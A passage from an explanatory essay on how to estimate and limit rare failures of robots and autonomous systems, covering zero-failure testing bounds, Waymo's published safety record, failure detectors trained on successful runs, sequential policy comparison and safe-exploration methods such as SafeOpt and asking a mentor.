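With the 1.96, a test for a difference in either direction has at most a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For failure rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 lifts with each grip. A robot that lifts 50 cups a day would need three months to test both grips. Rates of 10% and 20% would take about 200 lifts per grip, and rates of 0.1% and 0.2% about 23,500.

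The robot doesn't always need to find out which grip fails less often. If a failed lift wastes a few seconds, choosing the wrong grip wastes a few seconds per hundred lifts, which doesn't justify 4,600 test lifts. If each failure breaks a valuable cup, finding the better grip matters more, but the test lifts would break about 69 cups.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that often no one can show that critical software meets its requirements. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems had prompted the paper. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about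 340,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 340 years for a thousand machines.

The uniform prior leads to a similar difficulty. After a long test of n runs without failure, the chance that the next n runs all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. Much stronger confidence has to come from evidence other than the test. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

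Butler and Finelli, also writing in 1993, concluded that knowledge of a system's internal structure could not reduce the amount of testing to a practical level. Suppose a system runs two separately written programs and fails only when both are wrong. If each is wrong once in 10,000 cases and their errors are independent, the system fails once in 100 million. But both programmers may have misunderstood the same requirement, just as a worn gripper pad can make both options in a robot's fallback fail. Testing the pair to show that joint failures are as rare as independence implies would take about 300 million cases without one.

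In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles.

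### The record of a driverless fleet

The newest published safety record of a driverless fleet, from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo (2026), covers almost that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The figures cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area.

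This record includes the death of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but a comparison with human drivers has to count such deaths on both sides. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, with about a 21% chance of one or none. Even if this was the fleet's only death, the record is too short to show that its death rate is lower. Their rate is also a poor match for city streets, because it is a national rate that includes motorways and country roads.

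The evidence is much stronger for crashes that happen more often. The approximate counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo published:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 185 | 1,026 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Three crashes are few, but the comparison is still informative because 58 were expected. The 95% interval for an observed count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the expected count is right, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

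The main uncertainty is therefore whether the expected number is right. Waymo calculates it from crashes reported to the police and miles driven in the counties where it operates, excluding motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so its human rate for those is, if anything, too low. The comparison could also err in Waymo's favour, because Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" until it has one.

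Some differences remain after these adjustments. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night, and its cities get almost no snow. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so on those miles there is no occupant who could be injured. The human average also includes distracted drivers and old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) therefore argue that the comparison may mainly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. The human average is still the right benchmark for estimating how the fleet changes the current number of injuries, but it is less suitable for judging whether the software drives better than an attentive person in a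 new car.

An independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, supports part of the result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted 64 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars that they judged a human driver would probably have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but in Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that this older and smaller study can't verify the figures for the full 271.3 million miles. Together, the two analyses make a large reduction in injury crashes on these streets likely, but they don't establish the effect on deaths.

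### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's record begins in 2019, so it almost certainly combines many versions of the software. If a major update had arrived at the end of March 2026, when the total stood at 220.6 million miles, the new version would have driven only 50.7 million miles by the end of June. Even with no deaths, its 95% limit would be 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

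Earlier miles are still useful after an update, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged. But counting them at full weight assumes that the update introduced no new faults. A compromise is to estimate how likely an update is to introduce one. Suppose the kitchen robot's lifts have been almost flawless, and an update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault. After 100 successful lifts, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 0.006% if it would make 5% of lifts fail, but only to 0.9% if it would make 0.1% of them fail.

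A short test after each update can therefore detect large new faults but not small ones. For small faults, engineers have to rely on the earlier record, and how much they can rely on it depends on what the update changed. A new voice for the robot probably doesn't affect the evidence about lifting, while a new grasping network may invalidate most of it.

### Near misses and measured margins

A system's behaviour can show a problem before the problem causes a recorded failure. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service to correct how its cars dealt with construction sites. Federal data showed no incidents of this kind in Phoenix, so a count of crashes there would have given no reason for the pause.

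A *near miss* is a run that succeeded but came close to failing. If the kitchen robot has ten near misses in 1,000 lifts, and there is normally one failure for every 20 near misses, its failure rate is about 0.05%. The weakness of this estimate is that the ratio has to come from actual failures and may change when the robot does. For example, a monitor that prevents small slips could make near misses rarer without preventing sudden drops.

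Measuring how close each run came to failing gives more information than recording only whether it failed. Suppose a cup falls if it slips 20 millimetres in the gripper. In 1,000 lifts, no cup falls, but 100 slip more than 5 millimetres and ten of those slip more than 10. The count of falls alone gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. If each further 5 millimetres makes a slip ten times rarer, the cup will slip more than 15 millimetres in one lift in 1,000 and more than 20 in one lift in 10,000. The estimated failure rate is then 0.01%, one-thirtieth of that limit.

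The same measurements also fit another pattern, in which each doubling of the distance makes a slip ten times rarer. The failure rate would then be one in 1,000, ten times the rate under the first pattern. We can't tell which pattern is right from the absence of failures, because a robot with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 lifts without a failure.

*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, offers a formula that includes both patterns. For many kinds of data, once a measurement has exceeded a high threshold, the chance that it exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

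(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly large values become rare. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which is the first pattern. In the second pattern, ξ is about 0.3. Both σ and ξ must be estimated from the few largest slips, so the result is uncertain. Even if we knew the first pattern was right, the ten slips above 10 millimetres could easily have been as few as five or as many as 18. The estimated failure rate would then be anywhere from one in 80,000 to one in 1,700.

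The extrapolation also assumes that failures are larger versions of the slips in the record. If a robot loses power, it may drop a cup that showed no earlier slip, so the estimate leaves out these failures. The measurements must also come from runs without a guard, because a monitor that tightens the grip when a slip reaches 8 millimetres would prevent most of the large slips.

Waymo publishes one figure of this general kind. In 41% of its reported collisions up to March 2026, the vehicles' speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. This shows that many of the collisions were minor, but one point on the curve isn't enough to predict how often severe collisions happen. Waymo has also released videos of its cars narrowly avoiding crashes. These can illustrate what the cars can do, but a rate can't be estimated from selected examples.

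### Detectors trained on successful runs

A record of successes can also teach a robot what a normal run looks like, so that it can raise an alarm when something unusual happens. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, developed a detector of this kind, FAIL-Detect, for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. With the best of the scores they tried, it works as follows:

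1. A neural network learns to convert what the robot observes in successful demonstrations into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. When it converts an unfamiliar observation, the result tends to lie unusually far from the centre. The squared distance from the centre is the score.
2. The researchers calculate this score throughout a further set of successful runs. They use some of these runs to find the average score at each moment, and the others to find how far a successful run normally rises above it. This gives a threshold that changes during the run. At least 95% of new successful runs should stay below it from start to finish.
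3. While the robot works, the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

Statisticians call this way of setting a threshold *conformal prediction*. The 95% guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated tasks: putting a square nut on a peg, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can and assembling a tool frame. To create unfamiliar conditions, they shifted the camera by 10 centimetres during the run. They also tested the detector on two real robot arms, which folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Here they pulled the towel away after the first fold, crumpled it and put a spatula beside it, or replaced the cleaning towel with one of a new colour.

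With the best score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. A user has to choose one score in advance, so they should expect somewhat lower accuracy. On the real robots, thresholds set in familiar conditions sometimes caused alarms in nearly every successful run under new conditions. Collecting successful runs in the new conditions helped, but a robot has no such runs when it first enters an unfamiliar kitchen.

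FIPER, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* described earlier, needs fewer successful runs. It used 50 for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. FIPER recognises unfamiliar images by training one network to copy the output of another, whose settings are random and fixed. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. FIPER measures uncertainty by generating many possible movements with the robot's control network and calculating how widely they are spread.

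FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, ranging from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. Xu and colleagues' best score averaged 69% in the same tests. The researchers chose each method's settings by its performance on these same tasks, so all the methods might do worse on new ones. The FIPER version with the best results has no guarantee against false alarms. It caught 91% of failures but raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. The two versions with a guarantee raised false alarms in 16% and 13% of successful runs, but caught only 72% and 59% of failures.

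Other detectors look for different signs of failure. Sentinel, from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. Using only successful runs and a description of the task, it detected over 97% of the failures in tests. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, detect failures from the uncertainty of a network that predicts what the robot will observe next. The detector in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to the control network and measures how much the resulting proposed movements differ.

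*Foresight* (2026), a detector for long tasks, learns from both successful and failed runs, each labelled with its outcome. A detector can learn from failed runs which unusual events matter, but these runs are hard to collect and may not include the next kind of failure. *Foresight* still sets its threshold from successful runs, and its protection against false alarms depends on those runs matching the conditions in which it is used.

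### Why an alarm score is not a failure probability

The guarantees from conformal prediction concern the chance of an alarm in a run that succeeds. A planner needs the chance that a run will fail, which also depends on how often the robot fails in general. FIPER's best version illustrates the difference. If it always catches 91% of failures and raises an alarm in 35% of successes, an alarm means very different things for different robots:

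| Share of all runs that fail | Chance of failure in a run with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% |

Successful runs can't supply the first column or show what share of failures the detector catches, so Xu and colleagues needed failed runs to test their detector even though they trained it without any. The share of failures in such a test may not match the robot's actual failure rate. In the ordinary towel-folding task, the robot failed in two of 50 runs, or 4%, but the researchers included both failures in a test set of 20 runs, which raised the share to 10%. This is a sensible way to test a detector when failures are scarce.

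Counting alarms instead of failures also takes many more runs. With the figures for FIPER, a robot that never fails would set off an alarm in 35% of runs, and a robot that fails in 1% of runs would set one off in 35.6%. Telling these two robots apart would take about 57,000 runs, even if we knew the detector's error rates exactly, compared with about 300 if we checked the outcomes directly.

### Judging a robot from a small number of trials

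Each trial on a real robot takes time, so researchers comparing a new control program, or *policy*, with an old one may want to stop early. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant produces too many false discoveries. If two policies are equally good and the researchers apply an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, they will find a difference about 14% of the time.

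*Sequential tests* allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one, which keeps the overall chance of a false discovery at the chosen level. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for comparing the success rates of robot policies. The test starts by assuming that the new policy is no better than the old one, and stops when the evidence against this is strong enough. The number of trials depends on how difficult the comparison is and stays close to the minimum possible. STEP can also compare more than two policies, or the same policies on several tasks.

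The savings are greatest when the difference is large. The formula used for the two grips gives about 20 trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 50% and 90% when the number of trials is fixed. A sequential test can stop sooner if the early results are clear. No stopping rule can make failure rates of 1% and 2% easy to distinguish, because most trials of either policy succeed and provide little evidence about the difference.

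*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to measures that carry more information than success or failure. If one robot usually drops the cup at once and another usually drops it just before reaching the table, both have failed, but a score for partial progress distinguishes them. The paper reports that such measures reduce the number of trials needed in both simulated and real tests. But the measure has to reflect what the user cares about, because a policy could make more progress on average and still break more cups.

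These tests are designed to choose between policies. A test that stops when one policy is clearly ahead often stops during a lucky streak, so the observed difference in success rates tends to be too large. This bias is related to the one Nie and colleagues found in adaptively collected data. To estimate its planner's failure probability, a team can run the chosen policy for a fixed number of additional trials and count only the failures in those trials.

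## Can a system test uncertain actions without causing serious harm?

If a failed action loses only a few seconds, a robot can learn by trying things and accepting the failures. Its main problem is then choosing trials so that few are wasted. If a failure is irreversible, the robot needs evidence about an action before taking it. That evidence can come from similar actions, from knowing a way back to a safe state, from earlier failures or from a person. Each source works only under assumptions that the robot can't fully check for itself.

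### Planning with a randomly drawn failure rate

A planner that always uses its best estimates can abandon a good action after one unlucky failure, as many robots did in the earlier example of the new lift. *Posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling, reduces this risk by drawing one value at random from each action's Beta curve and planning as if that value were the true failure probability. The curve narrows around the estimate as the record grows, so the draws vary widely only while the record is short. During that time, an action with a poor record sometimes draws a failure probability low enough for the planner to try it again.

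Suppose the robot has failed in two of 20 lifts by the handle and in its only lift by the rim. The Laplace estimates of the failure rates are 13.6% and 67%, so a planner that relied on them would keep using the handle. With posterior sampling, the rim has the lower sampled failure rate, and is therefore chosen, about once in 42 lifts. If its next trial succeeds, this rises to about once in 16. If the handle's true failure rate is 10%, the rim's chance of being chosen after its first failure never drops much below 1% per lift, so it will eventually get a second trial.

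Pan, Wells and colleagues (2022), in *Failure is an option*, applied this to robot arms that have to choose both their actions and the movements that carry them out. Their program starts with a flat curve for every action and works as follows:

1. It draws a success probability for each action in each state.
2. It computes the plan that would be best if all the draws were true.
3. The robot follows the plan until it reaches the goal or an action fails.
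4. The program adds the new successes and failures to its counts and, if necessary, plans again from the current state.

The counts carry over from one task to the next. In the main test, the robot was given five, seven or nine objects and had to move some of them to a goal area. It could choose which ones. A random-number generator decided whether each action worked. Each run had 50 tasks, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

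A robot that repeated failed actions needed about twice as many actions as a planner that knew the true probabilities. Another robot stopped using any action that had failed, and started afresh when it ran out of options. It did better but was far from the optimum. Posterior sampling came close to the optimum, often within the first few tasks. When every action worked 90% of the time, or every action worked 10% of the time, all the methods did equally well because there was nothing to gain from telling the actions apart.

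The team also tested the methods in a physics simulator in which some objects were too slippery to pick up reliably and a triangular one toppled when pushed. Posterior sampling again needed fewer actions on average over five runs than the two simpler methods. The evidence from a physical robot is much more limited, consisting of a demonstration with three tasks.

As with the cleaning robot, better plans don't show that the estimates were accurate. Pan and colleagues note that the estimates would converge if the robot tried everything infinitely often, which it has no reason to do.

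Drawing from the curves also does not account for how bad a failure would be. With the handle's record above, the robot would try a new grip on about 14% of lifts, whether it was holding a plastic cup or a lit candle. Pan and colleagues left irreversible actions to future work.

### Choosing an experiment for what it can teach

Pan's robot learned while it did its tasks, but in *Active Learning of Abstract Plan Feasibility*, Noseworthy, Moses and colleagues (2021) gave a robot arm time to experiment before it had any task. The robot stacked plywood blocks, some containing a lead ball that shifted their centre of mass. A plan was a sequence of placements, which succeeded if the tower stood.

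Ten neural networks predicted the chance that a proposed tower would stand. The robot scored each possible experiment by how much the networks disagreed about it:

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 0 for a certain outcome. If all ten networks predict a 50% chance for a tower, its score is 0 because their predictions are identical. If five networks predict 95% and five predict 5%, the average is also 50%, but the score is about 0.71 bits. Building that tower will provide strong evidence against one of the two groups.

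The robot also used the fact that a plan fails if its opening part fails. If a tower collapses at the second block, the robot learns nothing about the third. To value an experiment, it therefore multiplies each step's score by the chance that all earlier steps work, then adds up the results. A third block with a score of 0.7 bits adds 0.67 bits if the tower below it has a 95% chance of standing, but only 0.14 bits if that chance is 20%.

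After 200 practice towers in simulation, a robot that chose experiments this way was good at building tall towers. A robot that picked each block for that block's score, ignoring whether the tower below would stand, needed about 800 practice towers to become reasonably good.

The physical robot followed a simpler rule and only extended towers that had already stood. It built 400 towers in 55 hours, checking each placement with a camera on its wrist and clearing away fallen blocks. People stepped in when it got stuck, for instance because a block had fallen off the table. The researchers then gave it ten new blocks and asked for tall towers, towers with a long overhang and towers with as much unsupported area as possible. They compared three ways of predicting which towers would stand:

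| Prediction method | Tall | Long overhang | Unsupported area | Total standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the robot's experiments | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 27/30 |
| Simulation with random placement errors | 6/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 | 24/30 |
| Calculation assuming perfect placement | 7/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 11/30 |

The experiments clearly taught the robot something that the calculation left out. The gap between 27 and 24 could easily be luck.

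The robot favoured towers on which its networks' predictions disagreed, so the share of the 400 that fell is not a valid estimate of the failure rate for ordinary towers. The networks can still make useful predictions because they take the blocks and their positions into account.

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from single experiments to skills. Their robot estimates how reliable each skill is, predicts how much practice would improve it, and practises the skill whose improvement should help most with future tasks. After practising on its own for a few hours, a real mobile robot got better at two long tasks.

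### When the only test is to take the risk

A fallen block can be put back on the table, but some failures can't be undone. Suppose the kitchen robot finds two unlabelled bottles, one containing polish and the other a solvent that would permanently ruin the worktop. Nothing the robot has seen helps it tell them apart.

Suppose a robot has two bottles, one of polish and one of solvent that would ruin the worktop, and can't tell which is which. Let q be the probability that its program picks the left bottle rather than the right. The robot ruins the worktop with probability q if the solvent is on the left, and 1 − q if it is on the right. One of these is at least 50%, so no program can do well in both cases. The robot could leave both bottles alone, but then the worktop would never get polished. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues,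 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed what happens to an agent that insists on finding the best policy anyway. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its prospects approach the best available from its current position:

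V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the expected future reward under the agent's policy, and V*(h) is the expected future reward under the best policy from that point. This standard is lenient because even an agent at the bottom of a cliff can meet it, since no policy would do better from there.

The theorem assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal rewards for ever. Any event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting a recognisable situation in which some fixed procedure would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or becomes unable to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

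The proof supposes that the agent stops trying some procedure after n attempts. Everything it has seen also fits an imaginary environment in which attempt n + 1 brings maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. For ε = 0.1%, this limit is about 5% after 3,000 attempts.

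A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that meet the standard only on average over time, including one that uses posterior sampling. Like these agents, Pan's planner returns to actions that have gone badly, but it isn't one of them because it considers only a fixed set of states and actions.

The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster would happen, and it doesn't apply to an agent that is willing to miss the best policy. A Bayesian agent, for instance, weighs the expected benefit of a trial against the expected loss and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.50 for never trying it. After a failed trial at step 100, another trial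 has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop. Its safety therefore depends on its prior, since an overly optimistic prior would keep it exploring for longer.

### Using nearby settings as evidence

The two bottles are a hard case because neither tells the robot anything about the other. Many actions have settings that vary smoothly, such as speed or force, and there a safe result is evidence about nearby values. SafeOpt, a method by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), relies on this. It needs at least one setting known to be safe, a measurement f(x) of how safe setting x is, a minimum acceptable value h, and a limit L on how fast f can change. Having tested x, it accepts a new setting x′ if

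lower(x) − L × |x′ − x| ≥ h

where lower(x) is the lowest plausible value of f(x) given the measurements.

Suppose the kitchen robot is learning how fast it can carry a full cup. On each trip, it measures the smallest gap between the tea and the rim to within 1 millimetre. The gap must stay above 5 millimetres. An engineer has told the robot that each extra centimetre per second shrinks the gap by no more than 2 millimetres.

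| Speed tested | Measured gap | Lowest plausible gap | Accepted speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm/s | 25 mm | 24 mm | up to 19.5 cm/s |
| 19 cm/s | 15 mm | 14 mm | up to 23.5 cm/s |
| 23 cm/s | 9 mm | 8 mm | up to 24.5 cm/s |

The robot has more than doubled its speed without spilling any tea. SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f(x) ≥ h in every trial, where δ is a small error probability chosen in advance. It also finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach through a chain of accepted settings, but it can't cross an unsafe range to reach safe settings on the other side.

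The guarantee depends heavily on L. If tea suddenly starts to slosh at 22 centimetres per second, the limit of 2 millimetres is wrong, and the test at 23 will cause a spill. The method requires measurements of the gap, not just a log of spills, and someone has to know beforehand how quickly the gap can shrink.

### Going only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let a robot explore only if it can probably undo what it does. A policy is acceptable if

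P(the robot can return to its starting state) ≥ δ

where δ is now a required level of safety, such as 99%, and the robot calculates the probability from its current beliefs about the environment. A rover might drive down a slope only if it is 99% sure that it could climb back up.

Those beliefs have to be reasonable before the rover sets off. A rover that wrongly believes its wheels grip on sand can satisfy the condition and still get stuck. Risk also accumulates over repeated trips. If the rover has an independent 99% chance of returning from each trip, it has only about a 37% chance of returning from all 100 of 100 planned trips.

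The condition can also forbid useful actions. A robot can't put an egg back in its shell, so under a strict version of the condition it could never learn to make an omelette. The designer would have to specify which changes are acceptable, and to do that they must already know something about the consequences.

### Accepting a limited number of failures

Some failures are permanent but affordable, like a broken cup. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, studied how a learner can identify the unsafe actions without trying them endlessly. Their simplest rule drops an action the first time it causes damage. It never drops an action that is perfectly safe, and if the unsafe actions cause damage with probabilities μ₁, μ₂ and so on, then

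expected number of tries of unsafe actions ≤ 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + …

For three grips that break cups in 50%, 10% and 1% of lifts, the limit is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 lifts. The robot breaks only three cups, one with each grip. The 1% grip accounts for 100 of those lifts, and until it breaks a cup, the robot uses it as if it were safe.

This rule is too strict for ordinary lifting, because every grip fails occasionally and the robot would eventually drop them all from its options. Castellano and colleagues therefore also allow a tolerated failure rate μ. After each try, the learner compares how likely the action's record is under μ and under a lower rate, μ − ε. It drops the action once the record is at least 1/α times as likely under μ as under μ − ε. An action that fails no more often than μ − ε has at most a probability α of ever being dropped, while the test eventually drops any action that fails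 more often than μ. An action with a failure rate between the two may or may not be dropped.

With μ = 10%, μ − ε = 5% and α = 5%, the paper's formula limits the expected number of tries for each unsafe action to 146:

1 + log(1/α) / kl(μ, μ − ε)

Here kl measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates. The formula gives a somewhat low limit because it leaves out how far the last failure carries the evidence past the threshold. Correcting for this raises the limit to about 179 tries. A grip that fails just over 10% of the time would then break at most about 18 cups on average. That is acceptable if the cups are cheap, but not if each failure injures someone's fingers.

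Damage can also arrive later than the action that made it unavoidable. To handle this, Castellano and colleagues mark a choice as unsafe if it can cause damage at once or can lead to a state in which every choice is unsafe. The marks spread backwards from the damage. For S states and A actions, the expected number of samples needed to find all the unsafe choices is at most

(L + 1) × (S × A / ρ) × log(S × A + 1)

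where L is now the longest delay before damage can appear, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. With 100 states, four actions, a delay of five steps and ρ = 0.1, the limit is about 144,000 samples.

This is a worst-case figure, but the proof assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state at any time. A robot that has just fallen down the stairs can't return to the top to try another action. The result therefore applies better to a simulator or a resettable test rig than to a robot in use. Castellano and colleagues accept that a learner that starts without a model can't avoid all damage during training. The certainty of safety in their method applies to the learned policy.

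### Learning from recorded violations

Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), starts with a collection of examples in which a robot broke a safety constraint. A neural network uses them to estimate the risk that an action will lead to a violation, giving less weight to violations further in the future. One policy then tries to do the task, while another tries to get the robot out of danger. The task policy's action goes ahead only if

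estimated risk(state, action) ≤ ε

Otherwise the recovery policy takes over. The network continues to learn from new experience.

The examples spare the robot from having to discover every danger itself, but someone has to produce them. People can do this in a controlled setting, for instance by deliberately knocking over plastic cups before the robot handles glass ones. The condition limits the estimated risk, so it doesn't guarantee protection from dangers that the examples don't cover. If the network wrongly rates an action as dangerous, the robot may never try it again, as with the new lift that many robots abandoned.

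### Asking somebody who knows

A person can tell the robot which bottle contains the polish, but a robot that always asks is of little use, so it has to decide when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, modelled this as T rounds in which an agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

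The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor recommended an action in situation x′, the action is nearly as good in a similar situation x:

|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. This resembles SafeOpt's assumption, but the agent doesn't need to know L. It only has to measure how far the current situation is from earlier ones.

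Similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds will do almost as badly as possible in the worst case. Such an agent has to guess in many situations, and the small risks add up. If it guesses wrong in 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, and each wrong guess carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1%.

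They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Their agent predicts what the mentor would do, and looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If the nearest one is close enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks. It also asks in some rounds at random, to improve its predictions. As T grows,

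P(mentor avoids catastrophe) − P(agent avoids catastrophe) → 0

(number of questions) / T → 0

where the first line is an average over the agent's random choices. The agent becomes nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. If the mentor is careless, this is a poor guarantee.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to doing the task well. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, never gets a reset and may never see the same situation twice. Its average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor tends to zero. The comparison includes the situations the mentor would have reached, so an agent that does lasting damage can't count as successful just by acting well afterwards.

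Progress can be very slow, however. In the bounds for avoiding catastrophe, both the share of rounds with a question and the additional damage compared with the mentor shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of features that describe a situation. After a million rounds, this factor is:

| Features (n) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 32% |
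| 10 | 53% |

With ten features, the factor would reach 3% only after about 10³³ rounds. These are worst-case bounds, so a real robot might learn much faster, but they don't guarantee that it would become usefully independent within its lifetime. The results are purely mathematical, with no trials on robots.

Cohen and colleagues designed a different agent, Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that the chance of a handover tends to zero and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps that gave a large, permanent penalty. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more on average over 20 simulations than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents,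 which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over control in about 7% of steps.

Mentee is safe only while the mentor chooses the actions. When it acts alone, it can still make a fatal mistake by generalising badly from what it has seen. A mentor who can veto actions might prevent this, but only if they recognise the danger in time. Cohen and colleagues point out that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed them.

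An agent with a good mentor can learn to act safely without ever learning how often the actions that the mentor avoids would fail.

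## Can rules and expert judgement replace observed failures?

People often know how an action could fail before a robot has tried it. They can use this knowledge to write a rule that forbids the action, or to estimate how often it would fail. The rule can work without any recorded failures, but the estimate still has to be checked against recorded outcomes, because that is the only way to find out how far to trust the expert, calculation or language model that produced it.

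### Rules that forbid and rules that give a number

People can write a precondition such as "do not lift with a wet gripper" from everyday experience, without any recorded failures. But it gives no probability, so a planner can't weigh the forbidden lift against another risk. If a cup is about to roll off the counter, a robot with a wet gripper has to let it fall, even if a wet lift would probably save it. A numerical rule, such as "lifting by the handle with a wet gripper fails 12% of the time", allows the comparison.

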